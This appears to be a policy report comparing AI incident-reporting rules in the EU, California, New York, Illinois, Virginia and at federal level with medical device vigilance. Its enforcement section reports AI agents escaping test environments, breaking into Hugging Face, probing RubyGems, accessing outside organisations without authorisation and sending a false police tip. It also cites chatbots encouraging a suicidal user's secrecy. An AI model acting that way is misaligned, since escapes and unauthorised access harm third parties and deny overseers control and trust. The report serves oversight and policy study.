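Outsiders also collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs. Editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The database listed more than 1,300 incidents in 2026.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection called the AI Incidents Monitor. Software gathers news articles, and a language model summarises each event and classifies it. An *incident* involves actual harm, while a *hazard* could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor contains thousands of entries, but they describe very different things:

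- OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) concerns a model that destroyed people's data.
- OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) concerns a company reorganisation.
- OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) concerns a company's warning about models it had not yet released.

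News coverage skews both collections towards dramatic events and famous companies. Reporters cover a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but not a woman who takes the wrong dose of a medicine and recovers at home. Publicity can also raise the number of entries without any increase in harm, as it can with device reports. Journalists rarely see the full conversation, so an entry may contain a family's account and a company's denial but not the evidence that would settle the matter.

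*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems on seven dimensions, including who submits reports, whether reporting is enforced, and what happens after a report. The incident databases are weak on the last two by design, because nobody has to report an incident to them and the company involved does not have to investigate. They can still draw attention to a new kind of harm, as a single report about a medical device can.

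### Comparison with device vigilance

Voluntary AI reporting most clearly improves on device vigilance where device vigilance lacks data, because AI developers can search conversations and count users. It is weaker where publication would embarrass the developer, because nobody can force the developer to publish. The table covers the ten weaknesses of device vigilance one by one.

| Weakness of device vigilance | Voluntary AI reporting | Reason |
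|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Worse | Developers set their own deadlines. Some disclose within weeks, but OpenAI reportedly kept quiet about the wiki until outsiders exposed it. |
| Misclassified events | Shares it | The developer decides what counts as misalignment and how much investigation a case needs. |
| Under-reporting | Shares it | Logs can reveal events that nobody reported, but rarely what happened to the user afterwards. |
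| Hidden reports | Worse | FDA at least held the device reports that the public could not see. A developer may be the only one with the evidence. |
| Withheld complaints | Worse | Software can group similar complaints, but the developer can keep the pattern to itself. |
| Missing denominators | Partly avoids it | Developers know how many people use a chatbot. OpenAI has published shares of users in apparent distress, but no rate of harm. |
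| Incomplete reports | Partly avoids it | The best accounts are far more detailed than most device reports, but many failures may get no account at all. |
| Slow studies | Avoids it at best | AISI and Anthropic published their investigations less than three months after the incident came to light. |
| Faults visible only in aggregate | Partly avoids it | Developers can compare millions of conversations, but they have to know what to look for. |
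| Thin oversight | Worse | No regulator has to check a voluntary report, and outside investigators need the developer's cooperation. |

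## Which laws make AI developers report serious incidents?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Only the EU law is broad enough to cover the death of a single chatbot user, though a developer could dispute that it does. The three state laws are mainly about disasters and models that escape control.

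Laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act regulates AI across the EU, with stricter duties for riskier products and more capable models. European Commission's *Article 3* contains the official definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

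- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires that harm actually occur. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller to a woman with kidney disease, and her pharmacist stops her from taking it. This near miss can count as a serious incident under EU device law, but not under the AI Act.

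The word "indirectly" also broadens the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. The system caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the system's error. Serious harm to health includes hospitalization and psychological illness that prevents someone from functioning day to day. The Commission based this list partly on its guidance for medical devices.

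The draft covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models. But both reporting duties use the same definition, so a chatbot developer has good reason to read the draft.

### The duty on the most capable models

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act applies to systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models with capabilities at or near the frontier. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

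The Act does not say how many days count as undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills that gap. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or comply in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, including OpenAI, but Meta declined to in 2025. The deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm:

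| Harm | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer doesn't need proof. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

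Under the Code, developers should also look for incidents. They can search news stories, police reports and social media, and tell users and operators how to report a problem. Reports from operators matter when the operator is a different company, because Article 55 puts the duty to report on the model's developer. If a bank builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, OpenAI must report a serious incident, but may first have to hear about it from the bank.

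A near miss does not by itself require a developer to report to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that it can still oblige the developer to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model.

In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reports about systemic-risk models. Both the template and the Code state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. US device law says the same about reports from device makers.

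### Why the high-risk duty rarely covers a chatbot

The European Commission's *Article 73* is closer to device vigilance. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later search for the cause. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider, so a developer could not replace a suspect model during an investigation without telling the authorities.

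Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one because the classification depends largely on a system's purpose. The Act lists high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, and also covers safety components of certain regulated products. As in device law, the relevant purpose is the one the provider states, and a company that sells a chatbot for general use has not stated a listed purpose. Article 55 can still apply because it depends on how capable the underlying model is.

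Suppose a developer offers its model as a general chatbot, and another company builds a recruitment tool on the same model. The recruitment company must report serious incidents under Article 73 because its tool is a high-risk system. The developer has no such duty for the chatbot, but must report serious incidents under Article 55 if the model is a systemic-risk model.

A chatbot sold as a medical device could be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but Article 73 of the Act would then require reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Device law would cover injuries and deaths.

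The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, no system is classified as high-risk, so Article 73 has little practical effect.

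The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also change who receives some of these reports. With some exceptions, a company that develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, but it does not appear to have adopted a final version.

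### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act has required developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, require measures to reduce risk and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also order a recall. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

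The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, so it need not rely entirely on developers to learn about incidents.

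By then, the AI Office already had a serious case to examine. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the AI Office.

OpenAI did not formally report a second incident, which involved the software registry RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, independent security researchers disclosed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and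 was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

Euractiv's headline described this as a failure to follow EU rules, but Euractiv acknowledged in the article that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents harmed nobody and OpenAI probably had nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt to exploit a flaw would be a near miss. The weakness is that OpenAI made the first assessment, and the AI Office would have had no report to check if outsiders had not found the agents' traces.

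Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had filed a report about it, but Euractiv later reported that it had not, and that OpenAI's earlier report concerned Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is probably more accurate, because it distinguishes the three incidents and the Commission's spokesperson had spoken to Euractiv directly.

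The Commission's AI Office found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient and asked for more. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

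In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office had apparently not opened formal proceedings by early December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the first cases could begin in December or January. The incidents at issue all involve agents that reached other organisations' computers, so they give little indication of how the AI Office would treat harm to a chatbot user.

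### Could similar incidents escape the EU duty?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that developers might not have to report future incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is more doubtful that the break-in had to be reported, noting that it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

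The wording of the Act supports Herbosch's concern about future incidents, because whether an incident is reportable depends on its consequences. Suppose an agent escapes a test, enters a hospital's computer system, reads a list of file names and leaves. It hasn't harmed anyone or destroyed anything, so the incident probably falls outside the definition. If the developer's safeguards fail in the same way but the agent permanently deletes patient records and the hospital has to stop treating people, the incident is probably reportable.

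A developer could try to classify a harmless-looking break-in under one of the other headings. If the agent copied personal data, the break-in might breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the Commission's draft guidance limits the fundamental rights heading to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Damage to a server might count as serious harm to property, but under the same draft, only if it made the server unfit for its intended use.

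The Code is broader, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also count such breaches as serious incidents. But those guidelines are not binding, and a company that has not signed the Code could argue that only the Act's definition matters.

The Act may also not cover incidents that happen before a model is placed on the market, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Many of the known escapes happened during tests, so a developer might argue that the Act did not yet cover the model involved. Andrš (2026) counters in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models that companies never release.

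The timing argument would not help a company whose public chatbot harmed someone, because the company has already placed the underlying model on the market. But the Act still does not require developers to report near misses, such as a chatbot giving a thousand people dangerous advice about their medicines that all of them ignore.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which the law defines as one of four events:

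- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

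A *catastrophic risk* is a risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The fourth event is the closest to a malfunction under device law, because it can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. If a model disables its monitoring software and hides this from its developer, the developer may have to report it even if an engineer notices within minutes. But this applies only if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe, whereas a device maker must report a malfunction that could seriously injure one patient.

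Within 15 days of discovering the incident, the developer must report it to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office.

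California's public records law does not give people access to these reports. The office can share them with lawmakers, other state agencies and the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary with no identifying details. Researchers can search FDA's public device reports for patterns themselves, but the public will have to rely on the state to find patterns in California's reports.

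The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law doesn't fine them if they fail to. The EU's maximum fine is far larger. At 3% of annual turnover, it would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

### New York, Illinois and what happens after a report

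New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that both define an incident essentially as California does, and that none of the known escapes has clearly met that definition.

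Shorter deadlines do not help if the definition excludes most incidents, or if developers are slow to discover them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. It would have met, or nearly met, a 15-day deadline that started at discovery, even though its warning came more than two months after the tip.

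The state laws also require less than device law once an incident has been reported. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) argues that state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore report on time but lack the records needed to establish what went wrong.

### The federal government

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report escapes by their models, as Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026. The reporting duties in force come mainly from state laws, which Congress has not overridden. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

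If the federal government introduces reporting standards at least equivalent to California's, SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise them. Developers could then meet their reporting duty in California by following the federal standards.

The White House began asking for incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to use a practice form, but the form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

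The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance the same week. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

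In those respects the guidance is closer to device vigilance than any of the state laws are. However, it is voluntary and covers agents that break out of containment during training and evaluation, so it does not apply when a chatbot gives a user a bad answer.

### Would one user's suicide trigger a report?

Suppose a man in Lyon talks to a general-purpose chatbot about suicide for several months and then kills himself. On 1 March his sister sends the developer the conversations, which include replies that encouraged him to keep his plans secret. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply, assuming it is in effect and covers the developer and the place where the man died.

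| Rules | Who receives a report | Deadline for a reportable death | Would the suicide trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | AI Office | 10 days | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority or AI Office | 10 days | Usually not, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Almost certainly not |
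| New York's RAISE Act | State of New York | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Federal guidance | Federal agencies | None that is binding | No |

Under California's SB 53, a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A developer might have to report one death if it had lost control of the model, but a chatbot that replies to its user in the ordinary way is still under its developer's control, however bad the reply. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that learns a user is in immediate danger has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone. The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois, although some states have separate laws for companies that offer chatbots to the public.

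The EU case is much stronger because the definition includes a single death and covers indirect causes. If the developer thinks it reasonably likely that the model contributed to the man's death, it has until 11 March to report the death under the Code.

Article 55 refers to serious incidents without requiring that they be systemic, and the definition does not require more than one victim. This wording would not support an argument by the developer that the article is meant only for systemic risks, which affect society on a large scale.

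The developer might also deny that the chatbot malfunctioned, especially if it had repeatedly told the man to seek help. The case could still meet the definition, which covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and the Commission's draft guidance gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. A developer that had instructed its model never to encourage secrecy about suicide would find it hard to describe replies that did so as expected.

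The developer's best argument against reporting is that its chatbot did not cause the death. US device law requires a report if the product may have been a factor, but the test in the Commission's draft is whether the person would probably have survived without the incident. If the man had been suicidal for years before he used the chatbot, the developer could conclude that he might have died anyway and decide not to report. The AI Office would then have no report of the conversations unless his sister complained to it.

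## Which laws make operators report harm to chatbot users?

No US state appears to have a law that requires operators of general-purpose chatbots to report an individual user's death or injury to the authorities. Virginia's Senate drafted a bill to create this duty in February 2026, but a House committee shelved it. Two California laws resemble other parts of device vigilance. One requires operators to keep certain records and accept reports about children, and the other requires them to count how often they refer users to a crisis line.

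These laws cover companies that SB 53 and the EU's Article 55 leave out, because the laws apply to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. The operator also runs the user's account, so it is usually the company a family would contact.

### Virginia's 15-day report

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), in the version the Senate settled on 17 February, is the closest of these texts to device reporting. It would have applied to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, including those of affiliated companies. It defined a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended questions, generates answers that nobody fully determined in advance, and can hold a conversation. Because this definition depends on how the software works, the bill avoided the intended-purpose test that keeps ChatGPT outside device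 law. It exempted customer-service bots and products that companies don't offer to the public, such as workplace tools.

Operators would have had to report five kinds of harm to a user:

- death
- a suicide attempt
- self-harm that needs medical attention
- a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent treatment
- a serious physical injury that needs medical attention

The bill's title refers to minors, but the reporting duty covered users of any age.

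Suppose a woman in Richmond writes to an operator on 1 June. Her husband is in hospital with psychosis after weeks of discussing a conspiracy with the operator's chatbot, and she attaches the conversations. The operator would have had until 16 June to report to the state's attorney general, half the time that FDA usually allows a device maker. The report would have had to include the date of the incident, if known, the date the operator found out, a brief description, the operator's basis for connecting the incident to the chatbot, and any action the operator had taken.

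The bill would then have required nothing further of the operator, which could have sent a supplement within 60 days if it learned more but would not have had to investigate or make a correction. A device maker must do both.

The bill also left out malfunctions and near misses. If the woman had noticed her husband's state earlier and he had recovered at home, the operator would not have had to report anything, even if the chatbot was telling thousands of other people that their suspicions were correct. The bill covered only harm to the user, so if the husband had attacked a neighbour, the neighbour's injuries would not have counted.

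The threshold for reporting is less clear than in device law. A device maker must report when information reasonably suggests a link between its device and harm, whatever the maker believes. Under the Virginia bill, the duty began when the operator learned of harm "arising from interactions with a chatbot", and the report had to explain why the operator believed the two were connected. An operator that saw no connection could have argued that it had nothing to report. The bill also did not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, whereas FDA's rules count any employee's knowledge.

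Reports would have been confidential, and the attorney general could have published only totals and statistics. This protects families, because even a short account of a psychiatric emergency can identify the patient. But it would also have kept doctors and researchers from reading the cases, much as FDA's summary programme kept surgeons from learning how often staplers failed. FDA now publishes individual device reports with personal details removed, which suggests there is a middle option between full disclosure and publishing only totals.

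The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately, so a report 30 days late could have cost an operator $1.5 million. A Virginia House committee's substitute text, dated 2 March, kept the same reporting duty and let the attorney general issue civil investigative demands, which are formal demands for information. The state could have used these to check an operator's account without first filing a lawsuit.

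### Why Virginia's bill stalled

The House committee carried the bill over and recommended that a joint committee of the legislature study it. Cardinal News (2026) reports that the bill was apparently one of several held back by an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws risked losing federal broadband money, more than $800 million in Virginia's case.

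The evidence about this bill is indirect. Cliff Hayes, who chaired the committee, said no AI bill could put the broadband money at risk, but the bill he singled out on those grounds concerned health insurers. Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored a similar chatbot bill in the House, blamed the order's "chilling effect". State senator Saddam Salim thought his colleagues were using the order as a smokescreen. He doubted the bills would have cost Virginia the money, and said the state could have sued if they had.

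The danger may have been smaller for laws about children. The Trump administration asked Congress not to override state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). But Virginia's reporting duty also covered adults, so it might not have qualified as a child-safety rule.

Industry groups gave the committee other reasons to wait, recorded in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The bill would have required operators to detect when a user was becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot or having a mental health crisis. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that this would mean continuous monitoring of private conversations. The Software & Information Industry Association warned of "state-mandated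 psychological surveillance tools" and asked lawmakers to pause the bill.

This is a serious objection to the detection duty, but not to the 15-day report, which required no scanning because the duty to report began only once the operator knew of the harm. Lawmakers could have kept the reporting duty and dropped the detection duty, but an operator that never looked for harm would then have had less to report than one that did.

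Both associations also objected to what they called strict liability for replies that operators cannot predict. The bill was milder than that, since it required "reasonable systems and processes" and did not make every bad reply a violation. SIIA wanted liability tied to actual harm, and it was right that the state could have fined an operator for a lapse that hurt nobody. But tying liability to harm would remove most of the deterrent against failing to report. If an operator concealed a suicide attempt, the state would have to prove that the concealment had injured someone.

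A separate rule would have required operators who knew that a user was in imminent danger to make reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police within 24 hours. The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, supported fast help but warned that a specialist hotline may be safer than a visit from emergency responders for a victim of domestic violence or an LGBTQ+ teenager. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, urged lawmakers to pass the bill, arguing that the harm comes from the design of the products, which parents cannot change.

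### Adam's Law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It had broad support, including from OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

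The law covers *companion chatbots*, which include any system able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative staff analysis of a June draft, goes further and names ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can be companion chatbots.

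Most of the duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots. An operator that excludes children must check ages and publish how it does so. An operator that does not check ages must give every user the protections meant for children.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), borrows four requirements from device regulation. The operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot or materially changing how the chatbot works, and must reduce the risks it finds. Developers replace their models often, so this could mean several assessments a year. The operator must also give outsiders a way to report incidents to it, preserve certain conversations and undergo independent audits.

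Suppose a 16-year-old girl in Sacramento attempts suicide in August 2027, and her school counsellor reports it to the operator along with some of her conversations. The operator must notify a parent as soon as practicable. It must also keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years, and it cannot delete her account during that time. Without this rule, the best evidence of what the chatbot told her could be deleted before anyone asked for it.

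But the rule has gaps. An earlier conversation in which the chatbot discouraged her from confiding in her mother might not indicate a risk of self-harm, so the operator could delete it. The operator also does not have to keep the model version that wrote the replies. And the rule does not apply to a child who developed delusions or followed dangerous medical advice, unless self-harm was involved.

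The wording is ambiguous too. The duty applies if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". The quoted phrase could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to the harm. On the second reading, an operator that denied any link could claim it had nothing to preserve.

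### Must any incident go to the state?

Adam's Law does not require an operator to report any incident to the state of California, even a child's death. The counsellor's report goes to the operator, but the law does not require the operator to answer, investigate or forward it.

The attorney general must set up a separate system for consumer complaints about companion chatbots by 1 January 2028. Like the UK's Yellow Card scheme, it will take reports from the public, but operators will have no duty to report to it. Unless the girl's family or someone else complains, the state may never learn of her case.

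The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the day the bill passed, lists a requirement for an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General". But the enacted text has two mechanisms and states no role for the attorney general in the operator's mechanism. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law also lets operators respond to an imminent threat by giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

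Audits will give the state some information, but not about individual cases. An operator with a chatbot already on the market must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, and then one every two years. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor checks whether the operator has followed the law and tested its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, but must keep that report confidential.

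The digests of successive drafts in CalMatters's bill record (2026) do not mention a duty to report incidents to the state either. But a comparison with the June draft shows that earlier versions would have given the state and the public more information.

| Provision | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Law signed on 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, using data from actual use | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot; data from actual use not required |
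| Outsiders' reports to the operator | Outsiders could also read one another's reports | No right to read other reports |
| Notice to a parent with a linked account | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any harm the law covers | As soon as practicable for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the operator offers a direct crisis line |
| Audits | Every year, with the full report sent to the attorney general | Every two years, with a summary sent to the attorney general |
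| Attorney general's public report | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Researchers' access | Anonymised audit data | None |

Outsiders' loss of access matters most for finding patterns. Under the June draft, a counsellor in Sacramento could have discovered that a teacher in Fresno had reported the same kind of reply, but the final law lets only the operator connect the two reports. Lawmakers may have dropped the annual public report because of cost, since the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) predicted major yearly costs for the attorney general.

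Adam's Law also has weaker enforcement for the duties that resemble vigilance. A family can sue under the law if a missing crisis protocol or a prohibited kind of reply harms their child, but not because the operator had no reporting channel or deleted the conversations. Only public prosecutors can enforce the reporting and retention duties, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that an amendment made days before the final vote had narrowed families' right to sue, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had influenced the change.

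### Objections in California

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the June draft. It argued that audits are expensive and that nobody can say what would severely harm "a reasonable child", because children differ so much. It also warned that forcing companies to disclose internal risk analyses would make them less frank and lead to lawsuits.

An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her risk assessment may leave out her worst fear. The final law requires operators to publish a general safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit, but they can keep the risk assessment itself private. An incident report is different because it can describe what happened without including the company's private speculation about why.

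TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243, California's 2025 chatbot law, and came before there was evidence of whether that law worked. It also argued that rules suited to a companion app would be wrong for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that audits and yearly assessments would be disproportionately expensive for small companies.

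Legislators met many of these objections by repealing SB 243's separate rules for minors, removing yearly risk assessments, dropping punitive damages and giving smaller companies more time before their first audit.

Children Now and Encode supported the bill but urged lawmakers to strengthen it, and Oakland Privacy wanted it to cover all users. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that the draft would create real accountability through audits, lawsuits and public incident reporting. The final law is weaker than the draft on all three, and it largely does not meet Oakland Privacy's request. If the girl in Sacramento had been 19 and the operator had verified her age, Adam's Law would not have required it to preserve her conversations.

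### SB 243 and the limits of counting

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers adults as well as children. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols. The reports cannot include personal information about users, and the office must publish data from them.

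Adam's Law leaves this duty in place, so California will soon have public figures that no device regulator has for its products, but they will be hard to interpret. Suppose two operators each have 10 million users, of whom 60,000 per operator express suicidal thoughts in a year. The first operator refers 50,000 of them to a crisis line and the second refers 10,000. The second has missed five out of six, but readers could take its lower figure to mean that fewer of its users are in danger. The law does not require operators to report the number of users or the number of missed cases, so readers could not tell which explanation was correct.

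The count also measures messages, so a million referrals could mean a million users who each saw one or 100,000 who each saw ten. As with device reports, a rising count may only mean more users or better detection.

The report's largest omission is what happens to users after a crisis referral. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those replies had been a crisis referral, they would have added more than 100 to OpenAI's total, but the report would not have shown that he died or what else the chatbot told him.

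The referral counts can still show that an operator's protocol barely works. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users have suicidal conversations. If each received one referral a week, the yearly total would be about 62 million. If OpenAI reported only 100,000, its protocol might be barely working, or it might have counted only Californians, since the law does not specify whether to include users elsewhere. TechNet's call for evidence about SB 243 is reasonable, but these counts can provide little of it.

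### Other states

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) does not mention a duty to report individual incidents in any of the new state laws it surveys. Legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). MultiState counts 12 states with new laws by the middle of the year, though it names only 11. All of the laws require operators to remind users that they are talking to software and to refer suicidal users to help. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require a response when a user threatens to harm someone else.

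Colorado's reporting rules are the closest to California's. A bill from the Colorado General Assembly requires operators to report to the attorney general every year on their protocol for suicidal users. The report could show that an operator has a protocol, but not how often it failed. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

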